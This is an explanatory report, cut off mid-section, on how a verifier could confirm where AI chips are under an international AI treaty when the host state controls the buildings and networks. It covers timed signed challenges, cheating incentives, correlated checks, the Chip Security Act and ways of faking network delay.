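# Proving where AI chips are when the host state controls the local infrastructure

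## What a claim about chip location says and how it is tested

Chip location verification means showing another party where AI chips physically are. AI chips are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, that developers use to train and run large AI models. Most of the methods come from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and American officials want to know whether a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is still in Malaysia.

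Verifying chip location would be harder under an international agreement on AI, because the party making the claim would be a government with the chips on its own territory. This government, the host state, could close the buildings that hold the chips and rewire the networks that connect them. The verifier, either a rival government or an international inspectorate, would need to get reliable evidence from a state that may be cheating.

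### Why an agreement would need to know

Developing AI models takes data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave few traces, while hardware takes up space, draws power and comes from a small number of factories. Because of this difference, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can rule out a covert and dangerous AI project if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something permitted. Location comes first because governments must find a chip before they can check its workload.

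They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres house AI chips, developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. They also accept that governments might no longer need to locate chips to govern them if strong enough controls were built into the chips.

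Enforcing an AI treaty may depend on verifying where chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a chip performs) and monitor those above 10^22. To make these limits checkable, the draft treaty forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility of a treaty that restricts where large computing facilities may be located.

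No such treaty exists, but diplomacy has begun. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that would, among other things, let independent experts check that developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The chips are where they should be" can mean that a particular chip is at a stated place, only that it is not in a forbidden place, or that the verifier has accounted for all the relevant chips. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

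Much later work draws on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report distinguishes the positive claim that a chip is in a particular place from the negative claim that it is not in a particular place. The negative claim is usually enough for an export-control officer. If a Japanese firm bought the chip, it hardly matters whether the chip is in Tokyo or Nagoya so long as it is not in Shanghai. IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmark servers (computers at known places that send challenges to chips and time the answers) would probably be enough to test negative claims worldwide.

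The negative claim, that a chip is not in country X, is much less useful against a host state. A government that wants to cheat can move chips from the declared hall to an undeclared one fifty kilometres away in the same country, and they will still pass every test of that claim. A treaty that relies on monitored facilities therefore needs the positive claim that a chip is at a particular site, or even in a particular building. Timing methods can locate a chip that precisely only with a landmark server very close to it, which in practice means on the host state's own territory.

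Precision also has a political drawback. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armed forces which regard chips as part of their strength will not want a rival to know where all of them are. A vaguer claim reveals less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure add-on processors that enforce rules on AI chips, includes a version in which the device measures its own distance to a landmark and then certifies only that it is in an allowable area. This would suit a state that wants to keep exact locations secret, but it would do little for a verifier who suspects there is a second data hall nearby.

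The claim that all relevant chips are accounted for is different because it also covers chips that nobody has declared. An undeclared chip never receives a challenge, so no number of successful location checks can prove the claim. Harack and colleagues describe a general asymmetry in which a state can easily show an inspector an object it has declared but can hardly show that no undeclared one exists. The number of chips is finite, however, so the more of the world's stock the verifier can account for, the smaller the hidden remainder can be.

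That remainder is currently large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Knowing which company owns a chip does not establish which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which was not meant to cover small ones, gives locations for only 15% of the chips.

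### One timed check, step by step

Scher and Thiergart described two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and compare them with a register, which is technically possible now but politically hard. Or the chips could prove their location remotely, which would require far fewer visits. The remote method has since advanced. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary version, based on timed checks, has run on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly to appear first on its Blackwell chips. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme based on mobile networks, still calls this kind of check the state of the art.

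The check starts from a chip registry, which lists each chip's identity, owner and declared location. The declared location is the claim to be tested. Each chip carries a device key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores inside it. The chip can sign messages with this key, and anyone who has the matching public number can confirm that a signature came from the key but can't forge one.

An attestation is a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and condition to a remote party. Nvidia already offers an attestation service for its recent data-centre chips, but it covers the state of the chip's firmware and security settings, and *5G CATS* notes that it gives no information about physical location. A valid signature would look the same whether the chip was in the declared hall or elsewhere, so the location has to be inferred from the timing.

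A landmark server picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The number has to be new each time, because if the verifier reused one, a cheat could record the chip's answer, move the chip and play the recording back. It also has to be unpredictable, or the cheat could have the chip sign likely numbers in advance. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, set out both requirements for a related scheme that identifies chips by small manufacturing differences instead of keys.

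The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the result back. The landmark stops its clock when the result arrives, and the verifier checks the signature against the registry entry. Only the landmark measures the time, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

The time between challenge and answer is the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so a short round trip puts a ceiling on the distance. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the chip can be at most

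*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

from the landmark, the division by two being there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 km. In a vacuum it covers about 300,000 km per second, and each millisecond allows about 150 km. (IAPS works with one-way times, for which the figures are twice as large.)

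One of IAPS's examples shows that the choice between these two speeds can change where a chip could plausibly be. A chip in Tokyo responds to a landmark in Osaka with a round-trip time of 9.33 milliseconds, or 4.665 each way. At fibre speed, which is an assumption about the cable, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for it to be in China. At vacuum speed, which is a physical limit, the same measurement allows about 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai.

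A verifier who assumes, for safety, that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum has to demand faster answers to reach the same conclusion, and honest chips on ordinary connections will often answer too slowly. After some trials with real network data, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

A fast answer shows that whatever produced it was nearby, but a slow answer shows very little, because internet traffic can take indirect routes. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. A late answer therefore doesn't show whether the chips are at the declared site or missing. Any agreement would have to specify in advance what follows from a late answer, since a cheating operator and an honest one with a congested line would both blame congestion.

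To keep false alarms down, the verifier will set a time limit somewhat longer than an honest chip needs. A cheat can use this slack to put the chip farther away. Suppose that the landmark is 50 km from the declared site, and that an honest chip needs 0.5 milliseconds for the round trip through straight fibre and another 0.5 for signing and switching. If the limit is 3 milliseconds, the slack is 2 milliseconds, enough for the chip to be another 200 km away. A chip anywhere within 250 km of the landmark could then pass, or within about 375 km if its link ran at close to the speed of light in a vacuum.

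Slow or erratic computation on the chip makes the distance estimate less precise. The fingerprinting method that Tee and Happel tested takes about 2.9 seconds per run. If the running time varied by only 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km in fibre. Any computation the chip does before answering must therefore be very quick or take a very consistent amount of time, and a cheat must not be able to do it faster.

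Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location more than using one. Each landmark gives a circle around its position, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which applies this idea to rented cloud processors, treats the overlap as an alibi, so a declared location outside it is false. A declared location inside the overlap passes the test, but so would any other point there.

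Even a perfect check covers only chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Each reading also covers only one moment, so what has happened since the last one must be inferred.

### The argument in five premises

The verifier wants to conclude from a valid signature and a short response time that the declared chips are at their declared sites, and that this limits what the host state can do with AI. The inference needs five premises and fails if any of them is false, however strong the others are. A host state can therefore put all its effort into undermining the weakest one.

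1. The time limit leaves too little slack for the chip to be elsewhere. This depends on the verifier's estimate of how fast a signal could travel between the landmark and any other site the host state might use. A private line that is straighter and quicker than the public internet changes the estimate, and a state can build one.

2. The landmark server is where the verifier believes it to be, and it reports truthfully. A circle drawn around the wrong point proves nothing. Mistakes of this kind occur without any malice. Of the 169 measuring stations that responded in the tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, one returned a time that was physically impossible from its registered position. For smuggling checks the verifier can put landmarks in friendly countries, but to confirm a declared site inside the host state it needs them close by, within that state's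 reach.

3. Only the named chip can give the answer. Strictly, the timing locates whatever holds the device key. If somebody has copied the key out of the chip, a stand-in can sit at the declared site and answer on time while the real chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart judged that the chips then in existence were probably not secure against the most capable states.

4. The hardware that the host state registered and inspectors examined is real and working, and nobody has opened or swapped it. A registry inherits the errors of whoever filled it in. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the case, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while the real machines had already gone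 to China. A firm would have managed that without a government's help.

5. The declared chips are all that matter, and their place settles who can use them. The first half is the claim about all relevant chips again, which timing cannot establish. The second half is easy to overlook. People use AI chips over networks, often from another country, so a chip can sit exactly where the registry puts it and still do work for somebody the agreement was meant to exclude. Its location tells the verifier whom to hold responsible for the building, and perhaps whom to ask for access, but the user may be anywhere with a connection.

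## Why a state is a different adversary from a lone spoofer

How hard it is to defend the five premises depends on who is attacking them. Most work on chip location assumes a lone spoofer, meaning a smuggler, firm or individual who fakes a location without controlling the infrastructure around it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual scheme, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia legally imports the chips, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. If those chips had to answer timed challenges, the smuggler would need to make them appear to still be in Malaysia, working in somebody else's building over whatever lines Malaysian carriers sell, with accomplices who might talk. The effort would have to cost less than the profit on the chips, and the smuggler could go to prison if caught.

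A host state that cheats on an AI treaty wants computing power that the other parties have agreed to do without. It may value that power as it values weapons, in which case the chips' resale price would not limit what it spends on cheating. It also controls the telecom carriers, the buildings and the police. It is harder to say what consequences the state fears, and this matters a good deal.

### Resources and fear

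IAPS sorts adversaries into three classes by how much they will spend and how much they mind being caught. Minimally adversarial parties, such as American technology companies, spend little on attacks and are very averse to discovery, so basic security is enough. Covertly adversarial parties, such as international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. IAPS thinks they call for exceptionally secure hardware or software. Openly adversarial parties, such as rogue states and their intelligence agencies, spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. IAPS wants provable security against them, and it puts treaty verification in this class.

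Taken at face value, this would rule out remote verification for now, because nobody makes an AI chip whose security they can prove. But a state with a large budget may still care about being discovered. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary that is one of the most capable states, has physical possession of the chips, and has billions of dollars for AI projects and potentially billions more for defeating verification, but still tries to keep its violations secret.

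Scher and Thiergart also warn against inferring what a state can do from what companies do now. An AI company may avoid a method only because it costs more. A data hall inside a mountain with its own power station would be a poor investment for a cloud provider, but a government might think it cheap. For this reason, they want verification to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures could still be useful, especially when combined.

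As IAPS points out, most timing schemes come from work on cloud storage, where the concern is that a provider will breach its contract by moving customers' data to a cheaper country. Such a provider is minimally adversarial, so a scheme's success against it is poor evidence that the scheme would work against a government.

### The covert adversary

*Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, models a party that may break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. The paper deals with computations in which several parties who distrust one another work out a joint result without revealing their private data. Designers of such systems had usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that cheaters will break them even if they are caught. Aumann and Lindell thought the first assumption too trusting for many commercial and political settings, and protection against the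 second kind of cheater needlessly inefficient. A system designed for a covert adversary has to expose an attempt to cheat with some guaranteed probability, but it doesn't have to make cheating impossible.

Whether that probability deters anyone depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance of discovery, *C* what discovery would cost the cheat, and *G* the gain from cheating. For a party that simply weighs expected gains against expected costs, cheating doesn't pay if

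*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a secret cluster of chips is worth $10 billion to the host state, and discovery would cost the state $40 billion in lost trade and retaliation. To deter the state, the verifier needs a better than one-in-four chance of discovering the cluster, which is far easier to achieve than certainty.

The inequality assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even after discovery. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for holding firms in a supply chain to their statements by requiring them to stake money, assumes that a cheat who is found out gains nothing. The penalty then has to exceed only (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, it must be more than three times the gain, compared with more than four times if the cheat keeps the gain. A treaty should be based on the higher figure, because a state that has already trained a model will still have it after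 inspectors find the chips.

Time can also help the verifier, because covert cheating has to escape detection at every check. If each monthly check has an independent 10% chance of exposing a diversion, the diversion has a 28% chance of going undetected for a year.

### When a treaty party stops fitting the model

Verifiers have good reason to treat a treaty party as a covert adversary most of the time, because a government willing to cheat openly would have no need to fake a chip's location. It could turn the inspectors away or withdraw from the treaty. Faking a location only makes sense for a state that wants something from the agreement, such as its rivals' restraint or continued access to imported chips.

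That changes when the state is preparing to leave the agreement. If it plans to withdraw in three months anyway, it will bear most of the $40 billion in lost trade and retaliation whatever the inspectors find. Perhaps only $5 billion depends on whether they find the cluster before the announcement, so even certain discovery would cost the state less than the $10 billion it gains. Better detection therefore can't deter it. Detection can still warn the other parties, and its value then depends on how many weeks of warning they get.

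Deterrence can also fail because discovery has no consequences. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) notes that Aumann and Lindell's work doesn't consider what happens after cheating is detected. When a check fails under a treaty, the verifier still has to show that the cause was cheating and not a congested line or a broken part, and then persuade governments to act. If the check has a 90% chance of catching the diversion, the verifier a 30% chance of proving the cause and the governments a 50% chance of responding, a cheating state faces a 13.5% chance of being punished. The penalty would have to be more than seven times the gain to deter it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a treaty may get more deterrence from a good procedure for settling disputed readings than from a more sensitive instrument.

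The gain may also outweigh any penalty. A leadership that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military superiority could accept years of sanctions to get it. Parts of a government may also weigh the consequences separately. A military agency might benefit from a secret cluster, while the foreign ministry and the country's exporters would face the repercussions if it were discovered.

### Checks that fail together

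Combining several imperfect location checks works well against a smuggler but may work badly against a host state. A second check adds confidence only if it can catch a cheat who has fooled the first, and a host state can use law, secrecy and ownership to corrupt several checks at once. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how confident a verifier should be.

A verifier might watch a data hall in three ways: a timed challenge from a landmark server at the nearest internet exchange, a camera over the racks, and readings from the local electricity company. If a cheat has a one-in-ten chance of fooling each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of fooling all three is one in a thousand. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a smuggler, because bribing an engineer at the exchange does not help him falsify the electricity readings. But the host state may own the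 electricity company, license the exchange and employ the guards who have access to the camera. If the same order corrupts all three checks, the chance of fooling them all may be as high as one in ten.

Suppose each of three checks has a 90% chance of catching a state that is cheating. Together they have a 99.9% chance of catching it if they fail independently, but only 90% if they all fail together. The difference matters little for deterrence, since a 90% chance of discovery deters nearly as well as 99.9%. It matters much more to a verifier who has seen three passes and is judging whether the state is cheating. If she initially thought there was a 20% chance of cheating, and an honest state always passes, three independent passes reduce that chance to about 1 in 4,000. If the checks fail together, it is still about 1 in 41.

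Real cases will mostly lie in between. Let *q* be the chance that the host state can corrupt every check at once, and *r* the chance of fooling any single check if it can't. With *n* checks, the chance of fooling them all is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *rⁿ*.

With *q* at 5% and *r* at 10%, three checks leave a risk of about 5.1%. A fourth check of the same kind, such as another camera in the same hall, lowers it to about 5.01%, and no number of further ones will bring it below 5%. But if the fourth check is out of the host state's reach and has the same 10% weakness, the risk falls to about 0.5%. The shipping records of a chip factory in another country might be such a check.

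*ECO/CPO-DAG* runs into the same difficulty among firms. Its formula accounts for firms that jointly falsify one event, but not for what the paper calls the more dangerous collusion, in which firms cover for one another and so lower the chance of detection. To limit that danger, it relies on at least one honest observer. A host state's carriers, utilities and guards may include plenty of honest people, but the law may forbid them to tell a foreign inspector what they know.

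Most large states have some such powers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. In the United States, a national security letter can compel a company to hand over certain customer records and forbid it to reveal the demand. Neither law was written to defeat an AI treaty, and a power to demand records does not let a government order forgeries. But governments already use the law to make private firms cooperate in secret, and a state may not need a law to direct a firm it owns.

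The argument has a limit, because a government that wants to corrupt the exchange, the camera and the electricity readings together has to involve staff at all three, and any of them might defect or talk to a journalist. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for similar reasons. One in ten is therefore the worst case in the example, and a treaty can lower the real figure by protecting whistleblowers. But a verifier who simply multiplies the failure rates assumes that the host state will never use its authority, when her job is to find out whether it does.

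### Rehearsal, patience and closed doors

The calculation also assumes that each attempt at deception has an uncertain outcome, but a state can remove much of that uncertainty through practice. It owns thousands of the same chips and can build a copy of the monitored hall, connect it to a copy of the landmark server, and rehearse until a method works every time. A smuggler can experiment on a stolen chip but would struggle to reproduce the whole inspection system.

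If the state can rehearse, "one time in ten" becomes the chance that it has found a reliable method at all. If it has, it will pass this month's check and all the later ones, and its chance of lasting a year rises from 28% to nearly 100%. If it hasn't, a cautious state won't try to spoof the check. The verifier sees only passes in both cases, so a long clean record is much weaker evidence than it looks.

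The verifier's best defence is to prevent the state from rehearsing every part of the check. The state can't practise against equipment it has never seen, or prepare a particular rack if inspectors choose it on the day. Firmware updates also help, because a spoofing method that worked on last year's version may fail on this year's, and the state may not find out until the real check.

A state also has the advantage of patience. It can lay a private cable before negotiations begin, leave some chips off its first declaration, or place an engineer at the company that will run the landmark servers. It can also comply fully while the agreement is new and closely watched, then cheat once monitoring budgets shrink. Hoarded chips lose value as better ones appear, but a government can bear that loss more easily than a smuggler with creditors.

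A state can also refuse entry. A company that turns inspectors away risks losing its supply of chips, and its refusal is itself a reason for suspicion. A government can say that the building houses a military programme. This may be true, so the verifier can't treat every refusal as proof of cheating. Unless the treaty sets how long a state may delay a visit and specifies what the other parties may conclude from a refusal, the state can use the delay to move or disguise what is inside.

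### What export enforcement has to find out

Export enforcement usually only needs proof that a chip is not in a prohibited country. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that chip designers build software that would let the owner of a controlled chip prove the chip is not in China (CNAS 2025). IAPS thinks such an anti-smuggling check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while locating chips in general still has several unresolved issues.

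The host country's government may also be on the verifier's side. Transformer reports that Singapore authorities charged three men with fraud, reportedly after evidence that chips were going from Singapore to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In some countries where buyers operate, American officials can carry out checks and, with the government's consent, install landmark servers.

Even a powerful state that backs a smuggler controls only the chips' real location, not the place where they are supposed to be. Chinese authorities could give a smuggler secure premises and excellent network lines in Shenzhen, but the chips would still have to appear to be in Malaysia, where China doesn't run the internet exchanges or command the police. Under a treaty, the real and false locations may both be in the host state, which would then control both.

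### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

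The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism on covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Both timed challenges and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman objects that a cheat could clear the building before a predictable visit, and that the deadline was extended from 180 days in the original bill.

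The Act is meant to produce evidence and would not switch chips off. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the sentence it quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence (a control that disables a chip outside a permitted area).

By December 2026 the measure was close to a vote as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip measures. The House text followed on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the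 House could vote that same week.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was possible. In his words, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which recounts the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

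In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

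### Which results carry over to a treaty

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares methods for export enforcement, including physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, CSET's name for timed challenges, met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings.

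CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what physical inspections and pings cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in pings and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

The four criteria would also work for a treaty, but each method has to be reassessed against them. Ratings for "secure" are the most likely to change, because a method can be secure against a reseller with a rented rack but not against the government that runs the exchange. Physical inspections may score lower on repeatability, since the host state decides whether inspectors can return.

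The cost ranking carries over least to treaty verification. Finding the most diverted chips per dollar is a sensible aim for an agency with a small budget and many smugglers to catch. Feldgoise describes that aim as disrupting large smuggling rings, and says enforcement can't stop smuggling completely. A treaty verifier may be looking for one hidden cluster that matters more than thousands of stray chips. It would accept an inspection that found fewer chips per dollar if that inspection could catch a state that pings couldn't. Avellar and Grunewald's list of export enforcement methods calls for the same caution, because they chose methods that governments could introduce in about a year at reasonable cost.

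If Nvidia's chips can report enough to indicate a country, and its engineers think the Act's measures are practicable, a treaty could build on that existing engineering. But Fleet Intelligence itself would provide weak evidence of location because the customer runs it, and under a treaty the customer may be the host state or a firm that has to obey it.

The Chip Security Act's record-keeping provisions could be more useful to a treaty than its technology. The committee's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make this compulsory, partly because the records could help to verify a later treaty. The records would be a good start on accounting for the chips that America has sold abroad, and some would come from sources outside the host state's control. But they would leave out chips that never left the United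 States and chips that China makes for itself, so neither country, the two most likely parties to a treaty, could rely on them for a full account of the other's chips.

The other provision in the committee's text would require exporters to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is free of illegal diversion, after a reasonable time for repairs. The original bill only had them report evidence that something was wrong. Under a treaty with the same rule, the other parties could ask the host state to account for a chip without first proving that a missing answer was deliberate.

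## Control of the network: what timing can and cannot show

The first premise is that the time limit leaves too little slack for a chip to be anywhere but its declared site. A host state can attack this premise by slowing any signal whenever it likes, since it runs or licenses the cables, or by building lines faster than the verifier assumed. Whether either helps depends on how the verifier uses the measured time. Writers on chip location often confuse using it to estimate where a chip probably is, based on typical internet delays, with using it to prove that the chip is no farther away than a certain distance.

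### Estimates and limits

To estimate a chip's location, the verifier first has its landmark servers, whose positions it knows, time signals between one another to measure how delay usually grows with distance. Several landmarks then time signals to the chip, and the verifier converts each delay into the distance that usually goes with it and combines these distances into a likely position. Nvidia's location tool seems to work this way. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, it approximates a chip's location from the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers, much as other internet geolocation services do.

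Location estimates can be accurate when nobody is cheating. IAPS cites research with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. Elsewhere, typical delays can be a poor guide to distance. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

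To set a distance limit, the verifier calculates *d* = *v* × *t* / 2, where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is a speed it thinks no signal can exceed. The result shows only that the chip is somewhere in a circle that may be hundreds of kilometres across. But a limit gives a false pass only if an answer arrives sooner than the verifier thought possible, whereas a cheat can distort an estimate based on typical speeds by answering either too early or too late.

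### What added delay can do

Delaying a reply takes no special equipment. In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues tested how well a cheat could use such delays to fake a location. They used 50 computers in North America, each taking a turn as the target while the other 49 acted as landmarks. A simulated cheat tried to make each target appear to be at 50 false locations, 40 of them American universities and 10 outside North America, for a total of 2,500 attempts.

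For each landmark, the cheat worked out how much farther away the false location was than the true one, then delayed its answer by the time light in fibre would take to cover the extra distance there and back. Where the false location was closer to the landmark than the true one, the cheat had no way to answer sooner.

The forged locations were inaccurate. Within North America, the estimated position was typically 1,143 km from where the cheat wanted it, or 671 km if the cheat knew the formula the landmarks used to convert delay into distance. The direction was usually about right, though, and the three targets in Canada appeared to be in the United States 65% of the time, or 89% if the cheat knew the formula. Attempts to appear outside North America missed by at least 4,947 km.

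Added delay can also be detected, because it enlarges the area in which the target could be. When Gill and colleagues discarded every result with an area above a million square kilometres, they caught 64% of the attempts by a cheat without the formula and 83% of those by a cheat with it. But when the cheat without the formula tried to shift the target's apparent location by less than 1,000 km, 74% of the attempts went undetected. A host state that moves chips from a declared hall to a hidden one will often move them much less than 1,000 km.

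These numbers come from an old experiment with few landmarks, and a modern network would do better. The geometry is the same, though, so a cheat who can only add delay still cannot make a distant target appear in the middle of the landmarks. Gill and colleagues therefore advise placing landmarks in the region the verifier wants to protect.

They also assumed that the cheat controlled only the links connected to its own machines and could not interfere with calibration, when the landmarks time one another. A host state can break both assumptions. If it slows traffic between landmarks on its territory during calibration, the verifier will learn that long delays are normal over short distances, and a distant chip will later look close.

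More evidence from the network doesn't necessarily help. Gill and colleagues also tested methods that locate the routers along the way as well as the target. These methods did worse than plain timing against a cheat that ran its own wide network and could invent routers within it. Every attempt to make a European computer appear to be in the United States succeeded. The false estimates also looked more precise than the honest ones, with a median estimated area of about 50,000 square kilometres rather than about 102,000. A host state is better placed to do this than the cloud provider they had in mind.

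A cheat whose true and declared sites are close together may only need to slow every answer by the same small amount, which makes the location estimate vague enough to cover both sites. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic, that is supposed to be about 100 km away in the Polish city of Gdansk. A uniform delay wouldn't work for a chip in South Africa that is registered in Canada, because an estimate vague enough to include both would itself be suspicious. The cheat would have to delay its answers to each landmark by a different amount, which IAPS considers harder but feasible for a determined state.

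Delaying a chip's answer cannot make a chip that is too far away pass a distance limit. If a chip has to answer within 0.6 milliseconds, a delay can only make it fail.

### Answering sooner than expected

Many older location tests relied on ordinary pings, which are unsigned and have predictable contents. *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed that a cheat could make such pings appear faster as well as slower. The paper simulated 2,550 attempts, half of which tried to shift the apparent position by about 7,600 km or more. Against the estimation method that Gill and colleagues had attacked with added delay, two-thirds of the attempts came within 1,700 km of the intended place, and more than 50 came within 100 km. Rejecting estimates that covered a suspiciously large area helped little, since a threshold that wrongly rejected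 8% of honest computers still accepted 71% of the forgeries.

Signing prevents this trick, because a chip can't sign a random number before receiving it. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) uses signed pings to let computers on blockchain networks prove where they are. A cheating computer can then only lengthen the time an honest landmark measures. With 450 landmarks, the scheme could place about 45% of honest computers within 100 km of their claimed locations, and about 95% within 1,000 km.

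Sheng and colleagues still derive distance from measured internet delays. To guard against dishonest landmarks, they discard the fastest readings, meaning those that cover the most distance for their delay. That makes sense if a cheat has to use the same internet as everyone else, but a host state can build a faster line than any in the sample.

Much of the delay on the internet comes from detours, queues and equipment along the way, and a private line avoids most of it. The cheapest kind is dark fibre, which is unused cable already in the ground. IAPS estimates that leasing a single strand between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, and adds that many potential cheats already have such lines. Studies of internet geolocation mostly assume, often implicitly, that the cheat has no private line, and IAPS found no calculation of how much delay such a line could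 remove. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still listed private fibre among the known ways to evade timed checks.

A verifier can allow for private fibre by basing the limit on a perfectly straight cable. But some links are faster than ordinary fibre, in which light travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Radio waves in air travel at almost that speed, as does light in hollow-core fibre, a newer kind of cable that guides light through air instead of glass. Trading firms already pay for chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey, because the round trip takes about 8 milliseconds by radio and about 13 by the best conventional fibre.

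IAPS thinks it plausible that a determined cheat would use such links, but doubts that they would always work, since converting the signal between fibre and radio at both ends takes time. A state can reduce that delay by putting the radio equipment on the buildings themselves. IAPS also suggests that route tracing and the records of internet providers and exchanges could reveal an unusual path. This is sensible advice against a smuggler, but a host state can order its own companies to change the records the verifier would rely on.

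The table shows what each method does to an estimate and to limits based on three different speeds.

| What the cheat does | Estimate from typical delays | Limit based on ordinary internet speeds | Limit based on straight fibre | Limit based on light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows all answers equally | Becomes vaguer, and may cover the declared site | No false pass | No false pass | No false pass |
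| Slows answers to some landmarks more than others | Moves towards a false position | No false pass | No false pass | No false pass |
| Uses private fibre | Moves, usually towards the landmarks | Chip can pass from too far away | No false pass | No false pass |
| Uses radio or hollow-core fibre | Moves, usually towards the landmarks | Chip can pass from too far away | Chip can pass from too far away | No false pass |

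Only the last column is safe against a state that can build anything. In that column, "no false pass" means that the chip is within the calculated distance, though the chip may still be far from the declared site.

### How far away a chip can be and still pass

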